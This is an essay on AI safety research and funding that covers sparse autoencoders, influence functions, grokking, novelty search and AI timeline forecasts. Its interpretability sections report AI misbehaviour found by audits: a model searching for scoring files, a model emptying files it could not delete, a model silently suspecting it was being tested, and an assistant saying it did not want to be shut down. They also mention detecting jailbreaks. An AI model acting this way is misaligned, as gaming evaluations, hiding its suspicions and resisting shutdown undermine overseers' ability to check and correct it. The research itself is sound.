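In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field, then in Cornell's psychology department, wanted to explain why simple cells in the brain's primary visual cortex each respond to an edge or bar at a particular place, angle and scale. They suspected that this is an efficient way to describe natural scenes, because any one scene needs only a few such patterns.

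They wrote each image as a sum of patterns, with an amount *a*ᵢ of each pattern, and had a program learn the patterns that minimised

(error in rebuilding the image)² + λ Σ *S*(*a*ᵢ)

Here *S* is a penalty for using a pattern, and λ sets its weight. One penalty they tried was the size of *a*ᵢ. Suppose an image needs 3 units of one pattern and 4 of another, and the two patterns are at right angles as vectors. The penalty is then 7. A single pattern pointing in the right direction would need only 5 units, since 3² + 4² = 5², so the program can lower the penalty by learning that pattern.

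The program learned from small patches of ten photographs of the American Northwest. Nearly all of its 192 patterns came to resemble the edges and bars that simple cells respond to. Grants from the US National Institute of Mental Health supported the work, and the paper does not mention interpreting artificial networks.

Machine learning researchers took up the idea and by 2011 were training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on images, according to *Position* (2025). Interpretability researchers needed something similar because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. In 2022 Anthropic researchers suggested an explanation called superposition. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but a network can store many more concepts if their directions overlap slightly and few are active at once.

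Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, recognised that recovering those directions was the problem Olshausen and Field had worked on, and cited their follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). Several of them were affiliated with organisations that work on AI safety, and they wanted to reduce the risk that AI systems might deceive people. Their autoencoder turns a model's activity *x* into a longer list *c* of feature strengths, then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

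*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*), *x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*

Each row of *M* is the direction of one feature, *b* is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α Σ|*c*ᵢ|, which has the same form as the 1996 formula.

One feature was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next. To score features in bulk, the researchers had a language model describe each one and then predict from the description where it would be active. In the early layers, SAE features scored better than single neurons and several older methods, but the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer.

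### The tests of 2025

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help with a practical task, recognising when a user wants to do harm. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on different prompts that included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. A linear probe, which learns one direction from labelled examples, was nearly perfect. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts, and extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

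The team made SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. This was part of the background to the company's dispute with defenders of ambitious interpretability. The simpler method that outperformed SAEs also treats concepts as directions, so an idea familiar from word vectors was more useful here than the one from neuroscience.

The comparison favoured the probe in one respect, because someone had to decide what it should look for and label the examples. An SAE finds features without this guidance, and *Position* recommends using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. The DeepMind team used SAE features to discover that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, and corrected the data. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on such problems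 with simpler methods.

### Where sparse autoencoders stand in 2026

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four leading designs reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for about 71 per cent of its variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all common, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An SAE can therefore reproduce a model's activity without finding the concepts behind it. This is a particular problem for safety because the most worrying behaviour may be rare.

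The researchers also trained SAEs on real language models while holding some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model, compared with 0.72. Good scores on the standard tests therefore cannot show that an SAE has found the right features. The results do not prove that SAEs learn nothing, because in the loosest version each direction could still turn about 37 degrees from its random start. A turn that size is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, with a feature the direction had nothing in common with at first.

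The tests also have problems. Chanin (2026) examined six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised against using two, partly because at some settings an SAE's score fell as it was trained further. He found that only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish similar SAEs, and four of those seven measured only how well the SAE rebuilt the model's activity. Researchers who used the other measures to choose between similar designs were often basing their choice on random variation.

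Sparse autoencoders still have practical uses. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses their features to compare models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose features linked to concepts such as deception and flagged training transcripts in which any of these features was more active than in 99 per cent of a comparison set. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored. In another, a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model, which had no tool for deleting files, emptied them instead. These examples gave Anthropic cases to investigate, but they cannot show how many bad transcripts the features missed.

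*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another, newer tool from Anthropic. One copy of a model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the activity from those words. Researchers can read the description directly and don't need a fixed list of features, which may have gaps. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the tool indicated that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions can contain false details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and confirm them with other methods.

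### Influence functions

Robust statistics is the study of methods whose results a few bad measurements cannot change much. In a 1974 paper, the statistician Frank Hampel used influence functions to measure how much a single observation changes an estimate. If ten measurements average 10 and someone adds a mistaken value of 120, the average doubles to 20, while the median may hardly change. Hampel wanted to help statisticians choose estimates that resist such errors.

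In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang of Stanford applied the idea to neural networks, to find which training examples were responsible for a prediction. Retraining the network without each example in turn would be far too expensive. Instead they estimated how much the error on a test case would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence = −∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(training example)

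The last term gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters, the numbers the network learns in training. *H* describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists that push. The first term converts the resulting shift into a change in test error.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, *H* would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem with an approximation that grew out of methods for training networks faster, a second piece of research put to an unplanned use. They examined a response in which an AI assistant said it did not want to be shut down. The most influential training passages mostly shared words with the response for a small model, but for the largest they shared its themes, such as survival and machines with human feelings. This suggests that such statements come partly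 from training text about AI. The method's estimates are approximate and can be unreliable for large networks.

### Grokking

In a January 2022 paper on how networks generalise, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. The networks soon memorised the training examples but failed the test. After far more training, sometimes a thousand times as much, they suddenly learned to fill in the missing entries. The researchers called this grokking.

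Neel Nanda and colleagues published an explanation a year later. They had trained a small network to add numbers and give the remainder on division by 113, much as a clock gives 2 for five hours after 9. The network had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle and to combine the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))

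Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The network did this for several values of *w* and picked the answer that fitted best. The mechanism had grown gradually while the test score stayed low, and the score jumped only as the network got rid of what it had memorised.

Developers worry that a model may suddenly gain a dangerous ability. Gradual internal changes can precede a sudden improvement, so measuring them might give some warning. But Nanda and his colleagues could measure those changes only because they had already worked out the mechanism a tiny network used for a simple task. Nobody could use the same approach to get warning of an unknown ability in a commercial model.

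Researchers developed step-by-step written reasoning to improve models' performance, and safety teams now also read it for warning signs. Its reliability is in doubt as of 2026, and Anthropic reported in June that the reasoning of its Mythos 5 model was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

### The lags

| Research | Counted from | Counted to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Hampel's paper, 1974 | Study of large language models, 2023 | 49 years |
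| Sparse coding | Model of the visual cortex, 1996 | SAEs on language models, 2023 | 27 years |
| Word vectors | word2vec, 2013 | Anthropic's account of concepts as directions, 2022 | 9 years |
| Grokking | OpenAI's report, 2022 | Explanation of the mechanism, 2023 | 1 year |

The lags were long mostly because researchers had to wait for language models worth studying, just as practical use of Fermat's theorem had to wait for computers. After interpretability researchers described superposition in 2022, they applied sparse autoencoders to it within about a year.

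### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

In 2020 Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, tried to estimate how much academics contribute to AI safety without meaning to. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, he compared them with the specialists, most of whom worked at organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, or on company safety teams. He put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000 and estimated the relevant share of their work as

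*L*(*kC* + *S*)

*C* is the share of AI research that aims to increase capability, and *k* is the part of that research that also helps make current systems safe. *S* is the share of AI research that aims directly at this short-term safety, and *L* is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with far more advanced systems. Leech then discounted the result by 80 per cent because the academics were not trying to solve that problem.

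With invented but plausible values (*C* = 90 per cent, *k* = 10 per cent, *S* = 5 per cent, *L* = 10 per cent), 1.4 per cent of the work is relevant. For 90,000 academics, that is 1,260 people, equivalent to about 250 specialists after the discount. A 2019 review of the field covered about 110 researchers. But *L* multiplies everything else, so the estimate depends heavily on how well today's safety work transfers to later systems, which nobody knew. If *L* is 1 per cent, the 250 become 25. Leech had little confidence in the exact figures, but he was confident that the academic contribution was notable and argued that it was at least of the same order of magnitude as the specialists'.

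One commenter gave Leech about a 30 per cent chance of being roughly right. The commenter thought alignment needs people who concentrate on it, and credited these specialists with about 70 per cent of the value produced so far. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, but the commenter considered two recent pieces of specialist work more significant than any of them. Leech replied that he had just happened across the nine and expected there were many more.

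His estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because companies and non-profits do a growing share of safety research, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Universities can rarely afford to train leading models, and companies limit outsiders' access to theirs. But academics can still do valuable checks. Korznikov and colleagues, most of them at universities and research institutes, trained each of their SAEs on a single processor in about 12 hours. Independent checks matter because company staff may not be free to publish bad news. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications.

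People also move between these settings. Subhash Kantamneni, first author of the 2025 paper that questioned the usefulness of SAEs, later helped develop Anthropic's newer tool for putting a model's activity into words. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from companies, non-profits and universities.

### Who would have paid anyway?

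None of this research needed money meant for safety. A health agency supported Olshausen and Field, and Google and OpenAI employed the people who developed word vectors and discovered grokking. The earlier formula, *ptsv/c*, should therefore be multiplied by *u*, the chance that the work would not have happened without the safety funder, which makes the return *uptsv/c*. If other funders would have paid for 19 projects in 20, *u* is 0.05, and the return on the safety funder's money is a twentieth of what the earlier formula gives.

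Safety funding made a difference later, when people with a specific problem recognised that an existing method might solve it. As in Cocks's case, this is an argument for hiring people who know other fields, here neuroscience, statistics and mainstream machine learning, and giving them time to try what they find. Doing so costs much less than funding those fields.

Safety researchers could apparently do better at finding existing work. Transformer reports complaints from academics in natural language processing that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they seldom engage with mainstream conferences and journals. But the case for having scouts look for useful ideas in other fields rests partly on successes, and nobody has counted the borrowed ideas that led nowhere. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show that a promising idea can take up years of work before anyone compares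 it with a simple alternative.

It also assumes that others will keep funding the research. The American government's proposed budget cuts would affect the NIH, which includes the National Institute of Mental Health. Companies may also become less willing to fund such work. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but that this would probably be harder now.

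### Fields without another funder

Defenders of undirected work can reply that these cases come from fields where somebody else had a reason to fund the research. Companies wanted better language software, and governments wanted to understand the brain. Nobody sells a product based on agent foundations, and Transformer reports that American federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research. If safety donors don't fund such work, perhaps nobody will, so *u* may be close to 1.

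The reply is sound but incomplete, because others may support research that industry neglects. Leech's nine academic contributions include AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent from 2000, and Gödel machines, a 2003 theory of programs that rewrite themselves once they can prove the change is an improvement. Both are about as abstract as agent foundations, and neither depended on safety donors.

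A high *u* also doesn't raise *p*, the chance of success, or *t*, the chance that the payoff helps with alignment. Many subjects without a funder don't deserve one. A donor who picks agent foundations presumably does so because a theory of agents might help people control advanced AI, which is already the start of an impact story.

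## Does a goal fixed in advance defeat the argument?

Unlike a government, an alignment funder gains only from discoveries that help with alignment. Safety glass, saccharin and a treatment for sickle cell disease would all count as successes for a country, but not for this funder. The objection is to the target premise, and it can succeed even if undirected research often leads to useful discoveries.

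### How often payoffs must land on target

Suppose that all projects cost the same and that all results that help alignment are equally valuable. As before, *p* is the share of undirected projects that pay off and *t* the share of those payoffs that help alignment. If *q* is the share of directed projects that help alignment, undirected work is the better choice when

*pt* > *q*

Some invented figures show how much *t* matters. If 5 per cent of 1,000 undirected projects pay off, and 4 per cent of those 50 payoffs help alignment, an alignment funder gets two useful results. If only 1 per cent of 1,000 directed projects succeed, the funder gets ten. The alignment funder should therefore prefer the directed work, though a government that valued all 50 payoffs might well prefer the undirected work. The undirected work would be better for alignment only if *t* were above 20 per cent, or if each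 of its useful results were worth more than five times as much as one from the directed work.

Nobody has measured *t* for alignment. In medicine, more than half of the private patents that came from NIH funding were outside the original disease area, but those grants began with some connection to health. *t* depends heavily on where a researcher starts. Someone curious about neural networks is far more likely to find something useful for alignment than someone curious about plague bacteria. A funder can therefore raise *t* by choosing the field and leaving researchers free within it. If *t* were 30 per cent, the 1,000 undirected projects would produce 15 useful results, more than the directed ones. But to choose the field, the funder needs a reason to think it matters for alignment, and that reason is a rough impact story.

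Defenders of undirected work can also argue that *q* is lower than it looks. If only one directed project in 1,000 helped, undirected work would produce two results to directed work's one. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that people who aim at a distant goal tend to reject the steps that would lead to it, which is a reason to expect a low *q* when the goal is ambitious.

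### Searching for novelty

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested this idea with small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. A program tried each network, scored it, and made new networks by copying and slightly changing the ones that scored well. In the usual version, a network scores higher the closer its robot finishes to the goal.

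The harder of the two mazes had dead ends close to the goal. Robots that finished in a dead end scored well, so the program kept breeding from them. To get out, later robots would first have had to finish further from the goal, which would have lowered their scores. Lehman and Stanley call this deception, meaning that the measure of progress leads the search away from the solution.

In the other version, called novelty search, a robot's score depended only on how far it finished from where other robots had finished:

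ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μ*ᵢ)

Here *x* is the robot's behaviour, the *μ*ᵢ are the *k* most similar behaviours among current robots and a stored set of earlier ones, and "dist" measures how different two behaviours are. In the maze, this difference was the square of the distance between two finishing points. Suppose *k* is 3 and the nearest robots finished 1, 2 and 2 units away. The score is (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. A robot that finished 10 units from each of its three nearest neighbours would score 100. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, another robot that finishes there scores close to zero.

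As a check, they also ran a version with random scores. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Scored by closeness to the goal | Scored by novelty | Scored at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 40 runs | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard, 40 runs | 3 | 39 | 4 |
| Hard with two walls removed, 100 runs | 2 | 5 | Not reported |

In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with 56,000 for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than assigning random scores.

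Novelty search had a smaller advantage when the researchers bred networks to make a two-legged robot walk. In 15 simulated seconds, its best walkers travelled 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for the best walkers bred by scoring distance. A robot that throws itself forward covers more ground than one that falls over while trying to step, so scoring by distance can favour lunging over the beginnings of a walk. Novelty search rewards any new way of falling, and once the robots have tried the simple falls, they have to stay upright to do something new.

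### From mazes to inventions

Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, apply the idea to science, education and art. Their central claim is that the steps towards an ambitious goal seldom resemble the goal. Early computers used vacuum tubes, for example, but nobody invented vacuum tubes to build a computer. The review *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* argues that someone who had the idea of computation a thousand years ago and set out to build a computer would hardly have begun with vacuum tubes.

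Stanley came to this view through Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose a picture, the site produced slightly different offspring, and other visitors could continue from any published picture. Stanley recalled in an interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Episode 130*) that people had found nearly all the best pictures, including a butterfly and a skull, without trying to make them. His team then had a program breed towards a chosen picture by keeping whatever looked most like it. This failed for all but the simplest pictures, because the ancestors of the skull did not look like skulls.

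The experiments with chosen pictures are better evidence than the vacuum tube, which is another example picked because it succeeded. The interview's host pointed out that people have also built computers from gears and electrical relays. Stanley replied that other routes would be just as hard to foresee. That may be true of many inventions, but a relay is a switch, and someone trying to build a calculating machine could reasonably have tried switches.

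### Where the maze comparison breaks down

Stanley and Lehman do not claim that novelty search will find a particular thing that somebody needs. According to FoAM's reading notes on their book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they compare it to a treasure hunter who finds many treasures but cannot say beforehand which ones. They also tested novelty search against the usual method on hundreds of random mazes. Novelty search coped with harder mazes, but both methods failed more often as the mazes became more complicated. They concluded that no method reliably reaches a chosen ambitious goal, though they accept that goals are useful when only a step or so away.

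This conclusion is little help to an alignment funder. Stanley and Lehman advise people to stop insisting on a particular achievement, and a scientist can follow that advice by moving to another subject. But a funder who wants AI systems to be safe cannot accept a different achievement, such as a cure for a disease, as a substitute. If Stanley and Lehman are right about ambitious goals, the funder has poor prospects of getting safe AI from either directed or undirected research.

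The maze with missing walls shows how much the results depend on a small space. Robots could leave the maze and always finish somewhere new in the empty area outside, without learning anything about walls. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 runs out of 100, not significantly better than the usual method's 2. Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, answer the worry that novelty search gets lost in a vast space. The possible networks may be endless, they point out, but the program searches through behaviours, and designers usually keep the number of those small. Nobody has limited the number of possible results in science this way. A mathematician can always prove a new theorem, much as a robot outside the maze can always find a new place to stop.

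The experimenters also gave the search some direction. They compared robots by where they finished, which made sense because the goal was a place. When they compared robots only by their final distance from the goal, so that two robots on opposite sides of it could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. So even a search with no goal depended on someone knowing which differences mattered. The equivalent decision in research is which field to fund.

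Another difference is that the successful runs in the hard maze took about 35,000 trials on average, and alignment researchers cannot run 35,000 projects. A computer could also check at once whether a robot had reached the goal, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about whether a project has brought them any closer to theirs.

The comparison also makes directed research look worse than it is, because the usual method followed a very crude measure of progress. One reader of the book review suggested that a directed search with a better measure, such as the route-finding method A\*, would solve the maze efficiently. That is true of finding a route on a map, but Lehman and Stanley were looking for a network that could steer the robot, which is harder. Still, the reader was right that novelty search beat only a search guided by one poor measure, not every way of pursuing a goal.

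Unlike the score in the maze, a good impact story can include steps that look like a retreat. Someone who could see the maze from above might write, "Go away from the goal first, then around the wall." The maze experiments are therefore a stronger argument against requiring steady progress on a fixed measure than against asking where the work is meant to lead. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* similarly argues that the more ambitious the goal, the less reliably a rising score indicates progress towards it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had the same problem with its technical score for sparse autoencoders.

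### A fixed goal with missing concepts

Some alignment researchers accept that their goal is fixed but say nobody yet has the concepts needed to reach it. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a version of this argument in "Embedded Curiosities" (2018). They study agents that are part of the world they reason about. The standard theory of rational choice treats an agent as outside its world, like a person playing a video game, but an AI system runs on a computer that it might alter or damage. Garrabrant and Demski wrote that they were mostly not trying to connect each of their puzzles to a particular way an AI system might fail. They thought the basic concepts of agency were wrong and defended curiosity as a reason to work on them.

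Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, called this kind of work "deconfusion" in a 2018 account of MIRI's plans, meaning work that lets people think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. One of his examples was infinity. Good mathematicians around 1700 reasoned incoherently about it, but students today can avoid their mistakes because later mathematicians worked out better concepts.

This reply partly meets the objection, because curiosity about agents is much more likely to help alignment than curiosity about whole numbers. Like Pasteur with the sour vats, Garrabrant and Demski can give an impact story that names the problem but not the steps to a solution. The doubt is about *p*, the chance that such work produces better concepts at all. The example of infinity does little to resolve that doubt, since mathematicians took a very long time to clear up the confusion about it and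 many other old puzzles are still unsolved.

In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Adam Shimi (2022), who worked at the alignment company Conjecture, makes a broader case for incomplete ideas. He says he would not bet on any existing alignment proposal but still thinks the field is making progress. He takes the idea of a productive mistake from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired a friend's gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". One of Shimi's historical examples is Copernicus, whose model of the planets at first predicted their positions less accurately than the old one. Another is complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, where researchers have learned more by asking why some problems are hard than by waiting for neat solutions.

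Shimi then considers current alignment work in the same way. He disagrees with how proponents of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer, state the problem, and with each solution they have proposed. But he values how it makes other researchers either solve it or explain why they cannot. He also suspects that theorems on why AI systems might seek power leave out something important about how agents use power, but he thinks they made the subject clearer.

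Historians can identify productive mistakes because they know what came later. Without that knowledge, a funder has to tell Copernicus from the many people whose models were worse than the old one and stayed worse, and Shimi offers only limited help. He borrows a question from the investor Paul Graham, who asks how an unimpressive company might become a great one instead of looking for its flaws. But anyone who applies that question to a research idea is writing an impact story for it. This moves the work of explanation from the applicant to the reader, which may be fairer to people who are good at research and bad at writing proposals. Shimi also notes that the researchers he describes all understand the main difficulties of alignment, so he is defending freedom for people who already have the goal in mind, not for scientists in general.

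### Theory that never meets a real system

Critics of agent foundations object that much of it has no connection with the systems companies build. Almost all progress in modern AI has come from experiments, often with methods nobody could justify in theory, and the critics expect progress in alignment to come the same way. Researchers who reason about an imaginary, unlimited intelligence get no empirical results that could show they are wrong.

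In terms of the earlier condition, the critics think both *p* and *t* are low for this work. A theorist might never find the right concepts, or might find concepts that apply to an ideal agent but not to a neural network that nobody designed in detail. The objection is strong, but it does not show that experimental work does better on the hardest part of the problem. Experiments on current models give quick results, but those results may not hold for much more capable models.

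*The Field of AI Alignment* makes the opposite complaint, that easy experiments draw researchers away from what matters. It describes two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves to work on AI policy. Bob works on an easier problem, produces some modest results, and keeps his funding. After many such decisions, most of the field consists of people like Bob, whether or not their problems are important. Bob resembles a robot that scores well because it is near the goal but is stuck in a dead end.

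The essay takes this description of the field as given, and its author admits to being unfair to the researchers it criticises. If the description is accurate, it counts against funders who reward visible output. But it doesn't support undirected work, because curious researchers can also drift towards easy problems. The author wants people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist to work directly on the hardest problems, which would be a more directed programme than the present one.

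### Are the governing principles known?

Deadline-driven programmes seem to do best when experts can already list the main open questions and the experiments that would answer them. Alignment meets this condition only partly. For existing models, researchers can test whether a method detects deception by training a model to deceive and applying the method to it. For systems much more capable than people, researchers have no agreed list of questions. Some think the central difficulty is supervising work that nobody can check, while others think it is the lack of a theory of agents. Researchers also cannot run experiments on such systems, because none exist yet.

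This supports the case for exploratory research, because a funder who backs only projects with a complete path to application will neglect whatever principles are missing. But such research still has a target. Cancer researchers in the 1970s also lacked basic principles, but better telescopes would not have helped them. Alignment researchers may be wrong about which principles they lack, which gives funders good reason to back several competing views of the problem, but not to fund whatever a scientist finds interesting.

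### When the payoff makes things worse

So far a payoff outside alignment has counted as zero. Some would be worse than that, because they would make AI systems more capable without making them safer. Let *v* be the value of a result that helps alignment, *h* the share of payoffs that speed up AI capabilities, and *d* the damage each of those does. The expected benefit of an undirected project is then

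*p*(*tv* − *hd*)

In the invented example, 1,000 undirected projects produced 50 payoffs, two of which helped alignment. If ten of the other payoffs sped up capabilities, and each did a fifth as much harm as a helpful one did good, the harm would cancel the benefit. Directed alignment work can do harm too. Training on human ratings, for example, presumably made models more useful and so encouraged companies to build more of them. A fair comparison of directed and undirected research has to subtract the harm done by each.

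This weakens the earlier suggestion that a funder can raise *t* by choosing a field close to AI, because that choice is likely to raise *h* too. A number theorist is unlikely to help alignment or speed up AI, but someone curious about how neural networks learn might easily do both. A single project often has both effects. An attempt to make models truthful might make their outputs match their beliefs more closely, which improves safety, or it might make those beliefs more accurate, which also makes the models more capable in general.

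### Impact stories only for risky work

The LessWrong commenter who defended curiosity in 2022 proposed requiring a clear impact story only for dangerous research. This has the advantage of leaving most researchers alone. Suppose 10 projects in 100 would speed up capabilities, and reviewers recognise eight of them but also wrongly flag nine harmless ones. Then 17 applicants have to write an impact story and 83 do not, and only two harmful projects get through without one.

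Reviewers may not be that accurate, and a rule of this kind would catch the obvious risks but miss some of the worst ones. A project to make training cheaper will probably make AI more capable if it succeeds, and a reviewer can see this even without being able to list all its uses. Other dangers come as a surprise. Hardy thought number theory harmless, and no reviewer in 1934 could have known that experiments on uranium would lead to a bomb.

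An impact story is also an odd test for dangerous work, because it describes the benefits. An applicant might explain truthfully and convincingly how a result would help alignment, but the same result might help developers build stronger systems sooner. The funder needs an estimate of both effects and a plan for who will see the results. In 2018, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new research private unless it had a reason to publish. Secrecy limits the harm, but it also prevents the payoff that defenders of free research value most, where someone from another field finds a use for a published result. GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret, so academics had to discover it again.

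The commenter's rule also doesn't address the target premise. It would exempt harmless research no matter how little it had to do with alignment. All 1,000 undirected projects in the example could qualify as harmless and still give the funder only two useful results.

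## Do short timelines defeat the argument?

Useful results from basic research have often taken a decade or more to reach practice, and two ideas that interpretability researchers borrowed from other fields took 27 and 49 years. In November 2026 a group of forecasters predicted that AI systems would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. If they are right, hardly any undirected work begun now will help with alignment in time. A larger panel of experts, surveyed that spring, expected general AI around 2050, which would give much more of this work time to help.

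### The fast forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a small research group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

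The biggest influence on them was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

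The group has changed its forecasts several times. It originally expected AI to write code without human help by 2027. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported in January that the group had moved this to the early 2030s. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration that METR found. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but a funder who had rebuilt a research programme around each update would have done so three times in a year.

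Other readers of the METR report mostly moved in the same direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

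AI companies have also announced timelines. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI wants to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this an internal goal and said the company might completely fail to meet it, according to HotNews.ro. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined partly as AI more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely. Company targets are weaker evidence than independent forecasts, because companies also set them to motivate staff and attract investors.

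### The slow forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey held in April and May. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 2047.

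Under the panel's definition, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. An AI system could take over AI research well before it met that standard in law, accounting and teaching, so the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists partly because people are forecasting different things.

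The survey also closed about six months before METR's report, and some of the panel's near-term forecasts already look too slow. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the longest software tasks AI could complete 80 per cent of the time would take a human about 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours in May 2026. This is a reason to give the panel's later dates less weight, though it doesn't refute a forecast for 2050, since progress on software may not carry over to every other job.

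For alignment, the point when AI takes over research probably matters more than the later point when it can do every office job. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. If they are right, much alignment research has to pay off before AI takes over research.

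### How many payoffs would arrive in time?

A simple model shows how much the dates matter. Suppose that a payoff which hasn't arrived yet always has the same chance of arriving in the next year, however long people have already waited. Lags then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If the median lag is *m* years, the share of eventual payoffs that arrive within *T* years is

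*s* = 1 − 2^(−*T*/*m*)

The table uses two median lags. The first, 17 years, is the one Grant and colleagues found in neonatal intensive care. The second, 3 years, is an invented figure for a field like machine learning, where researchers can test ideas quickly.

| Time available | Median lag of 17 years | Median lag of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (about the end of 2027) | 4% | 21% |
| 5 years | 18% | 69% |
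| 10 years | 33% | 90% |
| 24 years (about 2050) | 62% | Over 99% |

These percentages are the *s* in *ptsv/c*, the earlier formula for the return on undirected research. For research with a 17-year median lag, cutting the time available from ten years to one divides the return by about eight.

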